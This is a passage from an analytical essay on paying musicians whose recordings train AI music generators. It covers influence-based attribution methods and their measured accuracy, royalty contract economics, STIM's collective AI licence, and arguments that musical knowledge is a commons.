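Suppose the full model gives the track a log-probability of −5,000, and the model trained without song A gives it −5,003. A's influence is then 3. If a model trained without song B gives the track −4,999, B's influence is −1, so training on B made the track less likely. Deng and colleagues call this causal attribution because it measures what happens when a song is left out of training.

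For models that generate music one step at a time, such as MusicGen, a track's influence score is the sum of the scores for its steps. An advertiser who used fifteen seconds of a track would therefore owe only for the influence on those fifteen seconds.

This method can undervalue recordings that are close substitutes. If either of two nearly identical techno tracks is enough to raise a generated track's log-probability by 10, removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both score zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each track's contribution over every order in which the developer could have added the tracks, which gives each techno track 5.

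Calculating exact scores takes far too much computation under either method. Deng and colleagues used 28,000 training excerpts in their larger experiment, so removing them one at a time would have taken 28,000 more training runs. Suno would need tens of millions of runs for every new model.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Researchers can approximate the result from a single trained model. Training on a song pushes each of the model's parameters slightly up or down to make the song more probable, and these pushes make up the song's gradient. Researchers can compute a gradient for a generated track in the same way. If the two gradients agree, training on the song probably helped to produce the track.

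In a model with only two parameters, a generated track might become more probable if both rose, so its pushes are (1, 1). Song A pushes only the first parameter, up by 2, so its pushes are (2, 0). Song B pushes only the second, down by 1, so its pushes are (0, −1). Multiplying each song's pushes by the track's matching pushes and adding the results gives A a score of 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 and B a score of 0 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −1.

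The standard version of this calculation, the influence function, also accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. It uses a table with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, the table would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods such as TRAK and LoGra compress the gradients first.

All of these methods need the model's parameters, which Suno and Udio keep secret, so musicians could not calculate their own scores or check a firm's.

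Deng and colleagues tested TRAK and LoGra on two models that generate notes, not audio. They trained one on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music from a competition and had it generate 178 pieces. They trained the other on 28,000 excerpts of pop melodies and chords, transcribed by users of the website TheoryTab, and had it generate 500. The researchers then removed random groups of excerpts, retrained the models, and compared the actual changes with the estimates from TRAK and LoGra. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings of the groups match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

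LoGra scored 0.35 on the piano model and 0.41 on the pop model, TRAK scored 0.30 and 0.37, and random guesses scored less than 0.01. The estimates clearly contain information, but a correlation of 0.41 means that one ranking accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the other, which is a weak basis for paying musicians. The test also scored groups of excerpts, so it does not show how accurate a single song's score would be.

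### Influence and resemblance

A simpler rule would pay the recordings that a generated song most resembles. Courts already compare works for similarity in infringement cases, and software can do it without access to the model. Deng and colleagues tested three such programs on the pop model. CLAP and MERT compare the sound of two pieces, and the third lines up their melodies and counts the matching notes. Their scores' correlations with the retraining results were 0.014, 0.016 and 0.068, hardly better than guessing.

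The programs agreed with LoGra on the few most influential excerpts, which may include cases of memorisation. But some excerpts that sounded very much like the generated music had strongly negative influence. Perhaps a song that starts the same way and then diverges trains the model to predict a different continuation.

Human listeners did no better than the software. Fifteen college students rated the similarity of pairs of pieces from 1 to 5, and their 450 usable ratings broadly matched MERT's.

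The researchers also looked for "hidden influencers", training excerpts that had high influence scores for a generated piece but sounded little like it. When they retrained the model without these excerpts, it assigned the piece a lower probability than when they removed excerpts at random. A royalty based on resemblance would pay the owners of these excerpts nothing.

Payment by traced influence is awkward for musicians because they would have to trust a calculation that they could not check by ear or repeat. A guitarist may have had little influence on a generated song in which she recognises her own style, and she may be owed money for one that sounds nothing like her.

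### Turning scores into payments

Deng and colleagues simulated three ways of dividing the royalty on each generated piece among the highest-scoring excerpts: equally, in proportion to their scores, and by rank. Under the rank method, the second excerpt received half as much as the top one, and the third received a third as much. The table shows the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every excerpt earns the same and 1 if a single excerpt earns everything.

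| Rule | Top 1 paid | Top 10 paid | Top 100 paid | Top 500 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.983 | 0.864 | 0.466 | 0.262 |
| In proportion to score | 0.983 | 0.876 | 0.513 | 0.311 |
| By rank | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.704 | 0.563 |

With 500 excerpts paid, the top 1% of excerpts received 2.6% of the money under equal shares and 10.8% under payment by rank. Deng and colleagues conclude that a platform could choose how unequal to make its payments.

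The extreme inequality in the first column results mostly from the small size of the simulation. It covered only 500 generated pieces, so at most 500 of the 28,000 excerpts could receive anything. Even if 500 different excerpts had earned the same amount, the coefficient would have been 0.982. A firm whose customers generate millions of songs could spread the money more widely under the same rule.

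These figures also describe inequality between excerpts, not between people. If every excerpt earned the same, a label that owned 30% of them would still collect 30% of the money.

Paying more recordings also makes each payment smaller, and a song on Suno's Pro plan costs only 1.6 cents to begin with.

### When the estimates are too noisy

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, examined how much of a musician's pay should depend on such uncertain scores. Four of the six researchers had also worked on Generative Content ID, but their findings are much less encouraging. They score whole catalogues, because a firm pays an artist or a label and not a song, and they consider contracts of this form:

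payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × attributed revenue

Attributed revenue is the AI firm's revenue multiplied by the catalogue's estimated contribution. Errors in the estimate make the royalty unpredictable. A singer whose real contribution never changed might receive $300 one month and $20 the next. Zhang and colleagues assume that creators dislike this, and they subtract a penalty from the value of the contract:

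value to the creator = expected payment − (risk aversion ÷ 2) × variance of the payment

They then define informativeness, which is how far a change in the measured score reflects a change in the true contribution. It ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. In the simplest case it depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, the variation in the true contribution divided by the variation in the errors:

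informativeness = ratio ÷ (1 + ratio)

benchmark royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

The royalty rate must be between 0 and 100%. With a risk aversion of 2 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, informativeness is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.048, and the rate is about 2.4%. With the same risk aversion and a ratio of 1, informativeness is 0.5 and the rate is 25%. On $1,000 of attributed revenue, the singer's royalty would be $24 at the lower rate and $250 at the higher one, and the fixed fee would adjust to make up the difference.

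| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Rate at risk aversion 1 | Rate at risk aversion 2 | Rate at risk aversion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 45% | 22.5% |

The percentages themselves mean little, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure risk aversion in real musicians and its value depends on the unit of money. A musician with a risk aversion of 2 when counting in thousands of dollars has one of 0.002 when counting in dollars. Informativeness does not change with the unit, so the formula would give her two different rates. Comparisons between catalogues are more reliable. At any given risk aversion, the formula gives a catalogue with a ratio of 1 about ten times the royalty rate of one with a ratio of 0.05, unless the rate reaches its cap.

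To see how precise current methods are, the researchers further trained Stable Audio Open, an openly available audio generator, on 475 tracks by 22 artists, all released under Creative Commons licences. They repeated this 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time, and compared how well the models predicted 200 generated clips. Leaving an artist out made the prediction worse in 97.6% of the 4,400 combinations of artist and clip, so the catalogues had measurable effects.

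Two gradient-based methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK, measured the influence of artists' catalogues poorly, with a typical signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.05. At most one catalogue had a score precise enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee, and only with D-TRAK and a risk aversion of 1 or less. That catalogue belonged to a classical artist with 31 tracks. EKFAC gave what appears to be the same catalogue a score of the opposite sign.

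The two methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of more than 1,000. A firm could still divide a fixed sum in proportion to the scores if every score were wrong by the same factor, but the errors varied between artists. For six of the 22 artists under EKFAC, and three under D-TRAK, the score tended to fall when the true contribution rose.

The researchers calculated that current methods capture about 10% of the benefit of perfect attribution, and that capturing half the benefit would take a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher. They repeated the exercise with TRAK and LoGra on the melodies and chords of 100 pop artists, and no artist's scores were precise enough. LoGra's correlation of 0.41 in the earlier study was measured on music from the same source. A method can therefore rank songs in roughly the right order and still be too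 imprecise for setting payments.

Tracing individual musicians is probably harder in a commercial system. Each artist in the experiment supplied about one track in 22. In a collection of 20 million recordings, the same artist's 22 tracks would be about one in a million. Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of removing a catalogue varied more when the catalogue was larger, which makes the effect easier to detect. If commercial models behave in the same way, a major label would qualify for royalties much more easily than a self-releasing singer.

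A catalogue's average contribution to a month of generated songs may be easier to estimate than its contribution to one song. Random tracing errors partly cancel out over many songs, but errors that always favour the same artist would not.

The law firm Venable (2026) points out that existing royalty systems already work with samples, proxies and negotiated rules, which is a fair reason not to demand perfect accuracy from influence scores. But a collecting society can check a sample-based estimate of what bars play by visiting more bars, while the only full check on an influence score is to retrain the model.

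Competition may not improve attribution methods much either. In Zhang and colleagues' model of rival AI firms, the firm with less accurate attribution earns nothing from improving its accuracy until it overtakes the leader.

### What a profit-seeking firm would offer

The benchmark rate is meant for a firm, auditor or regulator that wants pay to follow contribution. Zhang and colleagues also found that a firm seeking only profit would pay no royalty, however accurate its attribution. It would pay only a fixed fee equal to what the creator could earn without the licence.

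Suppose a singer could earn $5,000 a year without signing. A fee of $5,000 is just enough to persuade her. The firm could instead offer $4,000 plus a royalty that averages $1,000, but then her income would vary. If she would give up $100 for a steady income, the firm would have to add $100 to the deal and would gain nothing in return.

Her $5,000 also shrinks as AI music spreads. In the model, her income without the licence is what she earned before AI minus what she loses to generated music, and that loss grows as other musicians sign licences and the generator improves. If the firm's own product cuts that income to $3,500, the firm's offer falls to $3,500 too.

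Some of the assumptions behind this result favour the singer. The model assumes that the licence replaces all her other income, which is roughly true of an exclusive deal. But the licences that firms have signed let musicians keep selling and streaming their records, so the singer needs only enough to cover what she loses by signing. When thousands of similar singers have already signed, she loses almost nothing, and the firm's most profitable offer could be close to zero.

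The absence of a royalty depends on another assumption, that the music already exists. In an extension of the model, creators choose how much effort to put into new work, and a royalty encourages them. The best rate for the two sides together is:

royalty rate = (−1 + √(1 + 4b)) ÷ 2b

Here b is the cost of the royalty's risk divided by the cost of effort. At the researchers' trial value of about 0.02, the rate is 98%. If the two costs were equal, it would be 62%. A firm that needed a steady supply of new recordings might therefore offer a large royalty, but a royalty can't improve a recording already made in 1985. The firm could also offset the royalty by cutting the fixed fee, which would leave the singer no better off. The extension also assumes that attribution scores are right on average, which the 22-artist experiment gives good reason to doubt.

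Rival buyers would help her more. If two firms compete for an exclusive licence, the winner has to match what the other would pay. Suppose the singer's catalogue is worth $10,000 to one firm and $8,000 to the other. She gets $8,000, even if her income without a licence has fallen to $3,500. But firms have no reason to outbid each other unless the licence is exclusive, and Warner and Merlin have each licensed more than one AI firm.

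A large rights holder can also refuse a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Zhang and colleagues assume that it then receives its income without the deal plus part of the gain from agreement. For example, a label might earn $3 million without a licence, while its catalogue is worth $10 million to the AI firm. If the two split the $7 million gain equally, the label receives $6.5 million. If AI music then reduced the label's income without a licence to $2 million, the payment would fall to $6 million. The label would lose $500,000, half of what a musician with no bargaining power would lose from the same $1 million drop.

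The singer has no such power on her own, but a union or collecting society that could withhold thousands of catalogues at once would have power more like the label's.

### STIM's licence and Sureel

STIM, the Swedish collecting society, introduced a licence in September 2025 that uses attribution. Desmarais (2025) reported that the first firm to sign was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets fans and creators generate music, and that Songfox would use technology from the company Sureel to trace its output back to human-made works.

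According to *STIM and GenAI Licensing*, a presentation by STIM's head of business development (Gozzi, 2025), a licensee pays a fixed fee each time it trains a model, a share of what its AI service earns, and a further share when people use the generated songs elsewhere, such as on a streaming service. STIM's *License for AI services* requires a new licence if the licensee retrains the model.

STIM divides the training fee equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the money from generated music by attribution or, where attribution is not reliable enough, according to how the firm used the works in training. This is close to the fee-plus-royalty contract that Zhang and colleagues model. Their results suggest that the fixed fee should make up most of the payment for now. They also warn that uniform terms, such as an equal split, tend to drive away distinctive artists, who have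 better alternatives and are the hardest for an AI model to replace.

STIM's members share the risk of a wrong attribution score, which a lone musician would bear herself. The licensee pays a share of its revenue, so an error should mostly move money between members and leave the total unchanged. If Sureel credited a songwriter with twice her real influence, Songfox would pay the same and the other songwriters would get less. If a licensee also trained on other catalogues, attribution would affect the total too, because it would determine STIM's share of the revenue.

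The standard licence does not cover large advertising campaigns, television, radio or film, which need separate agreements. That gives some protection to composers who work on commission. STIM also requires licensees to ensure that their output does not erode the royalty pool for conventional music. It is hard to see how they could do this, since the licence lets customers put generated songs on streaming services, where every paid stream dilutes the pool. Licensees could comply only if the services paid for those songs from a separate fund or not at all.

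CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* presents each output as traceable to the works that influenced it, and the revenues as "auditable in real time". STIM, however, calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and initially requires licensees to submit monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. STIM's description is more credible because it is cautious about a product STIM had reason to praise. Neither description includes an error rate.

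Sureel works differently from EKFAC and D-TRAK, so their poor results do not settle how good it is. Developers have to build Sureel into a model during training, when it learns what its patent calls "static attribution vectors", according to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*. It then assigns each training work a percentage of influence on an output. The pilot would be a good place to test those percentages. Its repertoire is small, so Songfox could retrain its model without one songwriter's works and compare the change with Sureel's percentages.

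Since Sureel has to be present during training, it cannot trace the output of models that Suno and Udio trained without it. The companies could add it the next time they trained a model from scratch, as Suno did for version 6, but that would not help musicians claim for the earlier models.

Sureel is also looking for customers outside Sweden. In July 2026 Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced a partnership that lets Symphonic's independent artists, labels and managers track the use of their music in AI-generated content and, if they choose, earn money from it. They will earn money only if AI firms adopt the technology and agree to pay.

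STIM limited the first version of its licence to works whose songwriters and publishers it had asked individually, with recordings from rights holders in Cora Music. In May 2026 STIM's members voted to create a separate category for AI rights. Since June 1 STIM has monitored these rights for every member who has not opted out, but it promises to license a work only if the creator has actively approved that work (STIM, 2026).

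This gives Swedish songwriters much more control than the major labels seem to offer their artists. It also means the catalogue will grow slowly, so an AI firm that wants millions of songs may not find it worth buying.

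## The argument that musical knowledge is a commons

STIM's licence and those that Suno and Udio have signed pay the owners of particular works. But a generator that makes a convincing Irish reel or techno track relies mostly on conventions that thousands of musicians worked out together, and nobody owns those. Drott raised this problem before Suno or Udio existed, in the article "Copyright, compensation, and commons in the music AI industry". He concluded that copyright cannot settle who should benefit, and that musicians need remedies designed for a shared resource.

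### Drott's argument

The firms Drott studied were mostly start-ups. Some sold apps that adapted music to the listener, such as one that matched a track to a runner's stride. Others sold cheap background music to people making games, advertisements and videos. Legal scholars were debating whether the programmer, the user or the machine should own the output, and Drott thought they had largely overlooked the music used as input.

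Drott claims that AI music firms make money from the shared knowledge of musical communities, including the conventions of their genres. He calls that knowledge a special kind of common-pool resource, meaning a resource that many people use, that is hard to restrict and that can be used up. If a firm earns money from what a whole community made, who should share in that money is a question of distributive justice. Drott thinks copyright cannot answer that question because it deals only with individual works and their owners. He therefore wants the money to reach musicians collectively, for example through a fund.

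Drott's case against copyright depends on how a model learns. In a passage quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, he discusses a composing machine that RCA engineers built in the 1950s, which used statistics on how often each three-note sequence occurred in existing songs. He argues that a song's real contribution is its effect on all the probabilities together, rather than the sequences it contains.

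Suppose such a machine learns from ten songs, each of which has the notes E and D in a row ten times. C sharp follows them once in one song and never in the other nine. After playing E and D, the machine will choose C sharp one time in 100. If one of those nine songs were removed, it would choose C sharp one time in 90. In Drott's words, "no input contributes in isolation", since even a song that never has C sharp after E and D affects how often the machine plays it there.

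It is still possible to give each song a share. Deng and colleagues measure a song's influence by comparing results with and without it. But the result depends on which other songs are in the collection, so any division of the money reflects a choice about how to count each song's influence. Scale makes the problem worse. According to Open Future's *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright*, removing individual works from the billions that train an image generator "has no discernible effect" on the model.

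Copyright courts usually compare one work with another. In 2015, for example, a jury decided that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". A generated track that draws a little from each of 5,000 techno recordings could be compared with every one of them and found not to infringe any of them.

Drott's premises also apply to firms that don't copy anyone's records. One firm he mentions trained its system on parts an in-house composer had written for hire, so no outside musician could sue. If those parts were blues riffs, the firm would still be profiting from the blues, and by Drott's reasoning it would owe something to the people who developed the style. But the composer also learned from them, and hardly anyone thinks a composer should pay a fee for knowing the blues.

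A defender of Drott could point out that musicians give back. A blues guitarist who learns from other people's records plays with others, may teach, and makes records that the next guitarist can learn from. An AI firm does little of this, and it can serve millions of customers at once. This is a reasonable ground for treating the two differently, but it concerns what the firm does with the knowledge and does not show that learning a style takes anything from anyone.

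### Ostrom's test

The best-known work on common-pool resources is by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Her prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), classifies goods by how hard it is to stop people from using them and by whether one person's use leaves less for others.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
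|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater | Public goods, such as weather forecasts and knowledge |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods, such as food and clothing | Toll goods, such as theatres and private clubs |

Ostrom classed knowledge as a public good, which counts against Drott's label for musical knowledge. But she treated excludability and subtractability, the two properties she used to classify goods, as matters of degree, and Drott qualifies the label with the phrase "a special kind".

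Research on shared resources began with resources that clearly shrink with use. In the 1950s two economists showed that fishing crews with no limit on their catch will together take more than the stock can replace. The biologist Garrett Hardin generalised this in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", and saw only two solutions, government control and private ownership. Ostrom and her colleagues found others. In California, water users had pumped so much groundwater that seawater seeped into the basin. They met in a private association to work out what to do, and eventually campaigned for a special district to replenish the groundwater. In laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they were isolated and anonymous, but took less when they could talk to one another.

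Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, criticised Hardin for assuming that a shared pasture must be "open to all". Many real commons have rules about who may use them and how much they may take. The musical commons has almost no such rules. Anyone can use a twelve-bar blues, however little they contribute to the music, and no organisation of blues musicians could stop them.

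Hess and Ostrom's later book, *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), defines a commons more broadly, as any resource that a group shares and that gives rise to social dilemmas, where people acting in their own interest leave the group worse off. It accepts that most knowledge is not used up, and lists the typical threats to knowledge as enclosure, pollution and degradation, and nonsustainability. This definition suits music better than "common-pool resource" does, but calling music a commons in this broader sense also proves less about it. Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg (2017) observe in *Knowledge Commons* that people have applied the word "commons" to all sorts of things for rhetorical effect.

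In a chapter of Hess and Ostrom's book, Levine explains that a knowledge commons includes ideas, the objects that record them and the facilities that keep them in use. In Irish traditional music, the ideas include the rhythm of a reel and ways to ornament a tune. The objects are recordings and tune books, and the facilities are archives, festivals and the pubs where people play together. Training a model on the recordings doesn't change the rhythm of a reel, but festivals need money and pub sessions need enough people who can play.

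### Does training use anything up?

Levine quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that a person who receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine". Similarly, a model that learns the blues does not lessen anyone else's knowledge of it. This is why Pollock argues in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* that knowledge commons differ fundamentally from traditional ones. Hess and Ostrom say that useful knowledge does more good the more people share it. A generator might then benefit the commons, since it lets people who cannot play an instrument make music that draws on the blues.

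Drott's defenders can accept all of this and reply that the blues survives only because people keep learning, playing and changing it, and that many of them need to earn money from music to do so. Drott answered the argument that machines will free musicians from dull commercial work to pursue their art by saying that this would mean "liberation from the ability to make a living". Morreale's *Where Does the Buck Stop?* quotes another of his arguments, that the existence of cheap AI music services may be enough to lower what composers of production music can charge.

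A simple calculation shows how this could wear down a tradition, and how slowly. Suppose a genre has 1,000 working musicians, and each year 5% of them leave and 50 newcomers replace them. The number stays at 1,000. If lower pay cuts the newcomers to 40 a year, the number will fall until departures also equal 40:

long-run number of musicians = newcomers per year ÷ share who leave each year = 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800

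After five years, however, about 955 would still be working. A lasting one-fifth cut in recruitment would have reduced the total by less than 5%, a change that surveys of musicians could easily miss.

Depletion is a plausible forecast, but so far there is little direct evidence that it has begun. Generated tracks still earn a tiny share of Spotify's royalties, collecting societies' income is growing, and Makridis found no sharp relative fall in American artists' pay. These measures leave out musicians' lost commissions and the number of people learning to play. De Berardinis and colleagues also cite research finding that earlier automation in music increased the number of musicians, although it changed how income was distributed among them.

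The risk probably also varies by genre. Many players at an Irish pub session earn nothing from it, so cheap generated reels might hardly affect them. Writing for television takes years of paid practice, and Beckmann warned that beginners are already losing work. The number of newcomers in library music would be a better early warning than the average income of all musicians.

Generated music could also pollute the stock of recordings that future musicians and models learn from. Generated tracks make up a large share of uploads to Deezer but get few streams, so a musician who learns from what people listen to will rarely hear them. But a developer who downloads every track could end up training largely on the output of other models.

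AI firms have their own reason to avoid depletion, since fewer full-time artists would mean less good new music to train on, as de Berardinis and colleagues point out. But this gives no single firm much reason to pay. If a $1 million grant to young musicians eventually produced recordings worth $3 million, split equally among five firms, the firm that made the grant would get back only $600,000, while its four rivals would get the rest for nothing. All five would gain if each had to contribute $200,000. Firms might also decide that they can manage with the music of the past century.

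Even proof of depletion would not settle which remedy to choose. *Governing the large language model commons* describes a similar problem with language models, in which developers keep drawing on other people's work and, without payment, the incentive to create it declines. Yet it proposes more ownership, with digital certificates of title on a blockchain and software that collects payment automatically. Hardin's two solutions would still be available, so Drott needs further reasons to prefer a collective one.

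### Fencing off what was shared

Shared knowledge can also come under private control without being used up, as openDemocracy points out. In their 2003 article, Hess and Ostrom described how digital technology lets firms extract value from resources that people had held in common. They quoted Ostrom's earlier remark that many such resources had gone unclaimed "due to a lack of technology for extracting their value".

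Genre knowledge seems to have been a resource of this kind. Before AI music generators, a company that wanted to sell techno on demand had to pay people who knew how to make it. Suno can now sell techno by subscription, using knowledge stored in its secret model parameters. Drott also mentions large free collections of MIDI files, which store music as notes. One had about 113,000 files and another 25,000, in genres including klezmer, tango and the blues. Anyone can learn from such files, but a firm that trains a model on them need not share the result.

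Still, a closed model restricts access only to the model itself. Suno's ability to imitate techno does not give it ownership of the genre, so a techno producer can put a bass drum on every beat exactly as before. A rival developer can also train on the same files.

Access could narrow in other ways. De Berardinis and colleagues describe HarmonyCloak, a tool that adds inaudible noise to a recording so that AI models cannot learn from it. Musicians have good reason to use it, but it would also hinder a university researcher studying the music. If training comes to require licences that only large firms can afford, small developers will have to stop, and a few companies will control the tools. The Living Library's *Beyond AI and Copyright*, a summary of a paper by Paul Keller, lists concentrated control over knowledge as one of generative AI's two main structural risks. The other is the decline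 of the institutions and economies that support people who produce information.

### Parker and Goldenfein's case against property

James Parker and Jake Goldenfein, who teach law in Melbourne, agree with Drott that AI firms are exploiting something collective, but think musicians are wrong to fight back with copyright. In their 2025 essay for Verso Books, they argue that a rock star who demands payment when a model trains on her back catalogue is in effect claiming a property right in rock music itself. If she wins, they warn, harmony, rhythm, genre and style could become private property.

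Proponents of the commons argument expect licensing for AI training to benefit labels far more than artists. The three major labels control around 70% of the global music market, so most licensing fees would go through them. A label or platform could also make consent to AI training a condition of its contracts, which artists with little bargaining power would have to accept. Proponents would rather AI firms helped pay artists a wage.

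They also argue that there is no obvious way to divide the fees. Irish folk music is at least a thousand years older than sound recording. If fees depended on the number of recordings, whoever had recorded the most would in effect own the largest share of the tradition. To see how much the method of division matters, suppose an AI firm pays $1,000 for learning Irish music, and the money is to be split among the following people.

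| Contributor | Tracks | Streams | Share by tracks | Share by streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler who records for tourist compilations | 200 | 1,000,000 | $901 | $100 |
| Popular folk-rock band | 20 | 9,000,000 | $90 | $899 |
| Piper from the 1930s, whom both imitate | 2 | 10,000 | $9 | $1 |
| Pub musicians who never recorded | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The two rules would send nearly all the money to different people, but both would give almost nothing to the piper and nothing to the people who kept the tunes alive without recording them. Parker and Goldenfein make the same complaint about rock. My Bloody Valentine made only three records, so counting recordings would pay the band less than its many imitators. They add that payment by streams could give Taylor Swift more than the entire recorded history of jazz.

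Their other example is minimal techno, a sparse and repetitive form of electronic dance music. A firm could count how much generated music is in the style of the producer Richie Hawtin and pay him accordingly. But Hawtin built on earlier music, and Parker and Goldenfein ask what Daphne Oram, Kraftwerk, Steve Reich and the genre's other forerunners would be paid. Royalties based on traced influence would not solve this problem, because they credit the recordings a model learned from and leave out the people who influenced the musicians on those recordings.

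These examples show that any division would be rough, but that is normal in music. Collecting societies rely on samples and conventions, and STIM divides its training fee equally among the works in its licence. A community fund would also need rules about who could receive money, and Hess and Ostrom describe knowledge as a commons without clear boundaries. An Irish music fund would have to decide whether a fiddler in Boston belongs, and a techno fund would have to decide whether Kraftwerk does. The advantage of a fund is that musicians could discuss those choices openly, as Ostrom's water users did, without having to prove who owned what.

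### Who profited when nobody owned style

Copyright developed in Europe and America around the idea of the individual author. It came to protect particular melodies, lyrics and recordings but left rhythm, technique and genre free for everyone. Parker and Goldenfein argue that this arrangement let white musicians profit from gospel, the blues and other Black music in the name of rock'n'roll. Elvis Presley, Janis Joplin and the Rolling Stones could legally take the style, instrumentation and attitude of Sister Rosetta Tharpe, Muddy Waters and Little Richard, as long as they did not copy the words or tunes. In practice, they add, performers often took those as well. Their later examples from abroad include Paul Simon's use of South African isicathamiya, a style of choral singing, and Diplo's use of Brazilian baile funk.

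This history is a problem for anyone who relies on copyright to protect musicians. The law valued the parts of music that one author could write down and sell, and treated what Black communities had built together as raw material. A label could sue over a copied chorus, but the people who had shaped the sound had no claim. Parker and Goldenfein see Suno and Udio as repeating the process "in reverse", since they use their models to make money from the parts of music that copyright left unowned. If record companies win payment for those parts, much of the money could go to the owners of the catalogues that the earlier appropriation helped create.

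The history is also a reason not to leave musical knowledge free for anyone to use on any terms. White performers had better access to radio, record companies and large audiences, so they benefited far more from this freedom than the musicians they imitated. In Hess and Ostrom's terms, gospel and the blues were open access rather than a managed commons, because anyone could use them and their communities had no means of setting terms or collecting a share. AI firms now have the same freedom and even greater resources.

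Black musicians would not necessarily have been better off if someone had owned the blues. In the 1950s the owner might well have been a record company, which could then have charged blues singers for using the style. Ownership would also have restricted Black musicians' borrowing from one another, which is how the style grew. The history supports a right to share in the proceeds much better than a right to exclude other players.

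### The rights holders' answer

Record companies can reply that they are not trying to own style. Parker and Goldenfein themselves say that the majors' lawsuits concern unauthorised copies of recordings, not songs that sound similar. A fee for copying 500 bluegrass albums would not stop anyone from playing bluegrass. A developer could hire a band to record new bluegrass tunes, train on those recordings, and owe the owners of the 500 albums nothing. Licensing a recording does not in itself let anyone own its genre, so the rights holders have the better argument on this point.

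The worry is more justified where payment or damages depend on what a model learned. If a court accepted market dilution, a label could recover money for competition from songs that copy nothing. An influence royalty would in effect pay for style. The line between a song and a style can also move. Critics of the "Blurred Lines" verdict complained that the songs shared little more than a feel. Licensing would need clear limits to exclude such claims, and the deals signed so far are secret.

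Copyright has also produced results, including Suno's licences with Warner and BMG and GEMA's win in Munich, although Modrzejewski and colleagues caution against applying that ruling to every model. Parker and Goldenfein wrote in September 2025 that the labels looked unlikely to win on training. American courts may yet prove them right on that point, but their claim that Suno and Udio do not reproduce existing songs was too strong. Drott's community remedies would require new laws or institutions, while musicians can already use any copyrights they own.

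Parker and Goldenfein's doubts about who benefits have held up better, since no label has published what share of its AI income artists will receive. In *A safe, responsible, and profitable ecosystem of music*, Campos Valverde and Kaye (2026) examine how the industry uses the language of protection, drawing on eight music trade conferences they attended in 2023 and 2024 and on 103 news articles and press releases. They call a policy protectionist if it aims to secure existing music markets and the companies that depend on them. Examples include suing AI firms and removing catalogues from online platforms.

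Such measures do not always protect musicians. In February 2024 Universal withdrew its catalogue from TikTok, partly because it objected to AI-generated recordings there. The withdrawal also muted songs by artists who had not signed to Universal, because someone credited on those songs worked with the company. Some of these artists relied on TikTok to find listeners. The music returned in May, after the two companies agreed a new licence.

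Universal was also working with YouTube on what it called "responsible" AI. Campos Valverde and Kaye conclude that the word in practice means AI developed in partnership with large music companies, which gives those companies more control over a new market. Their evidence comes only from Europe and North America and is largely public statements by people in the industry, so it is a better guide to strategy than to artists' earnings. But their conclusion fits the labels' later conduct, as they have both sued AI firms and licensed music to them.

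Campos Valverde and Kaye also criticise musicians' organisations, which want consent, payment and transparency, for assuming that everyone in the industry can agree on what ethical AI means. An established star with money invested in AI, a session player and a newcomer have different interests, even if all of them support copyright.

The industry does not always defend musicians' styles either. At one American trade event, an entertainment lawyer encouraged clients to generate a soundalike with AI if licensing a song or artist was too expensive or troublesome. A panellist from a music clearance company, which obtains permission to use songs, objected that soundalikes were not usually an acceptable way to avoid getting a licence and asked why AI should be different.

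## Levies, shared funds and wages for musicians

A genre has no owner who could license it, so several writers want AI firms to pay musicians as a group. Drott suggests a trust fund that would collect a levy, or an ownership fund through which musicians would jointly hold a stake in the firms. Other proposals include compulsory licences and a wage. Most of these proposals don't require tracing which recording shaped which song, which current methods do badly. But musicians could lose some of their right to refuse the use of their music, and a levy on today's music generators would raise only a small sum for each person.

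### The recording ban of 1942

American musicians won a fund of this kind in the 1940s. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) told its members to stop making records. According to Jacques and Flynn's *Protecting Human Creativity in AI-Generated Music*, the union objected that "canned music" harmed musicians who relied on live work, while a few large companies kept the profits. Record companies tried to get around the ban with voice-only recordings. Jukebox operators argued that some businesses would never have hired a band. Suno's backers now make a similar argument about people who generate birthday songs.

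Between September 1943 and November 1944, the record companies gave in and agreed to pay the union a set amount for every record, depending on its size and price. The union divided the money among its branches according to membership and spent it on free concerts in the United States and Canada, paying the players union rates. In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled. After the union's second recording ban, in 1948, an independent trustee took charge of the payments, and the fund became the Music Performance Trust Fund.

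The fund compensated musicians for lost live work, not for the use of their recordings. A dance-band trumpeter who had never made a record could benefit from it, whereas a licence fee from Suno goes to whoever owns the music. But the AFM had strong bargaining power because the record companies needed its members to make new records. An AI firm can manage with existing recordings for much longer, so musicians today would probably need a law to get a similar fund.

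### Levies on home copying

West Germany introduced a levy on recording equipment in 1965 because people were taping music at home and nobody could track what they copied. Many other countries followed with charges on blank tapes, discs and devices, and collecting societies usually share out the money.

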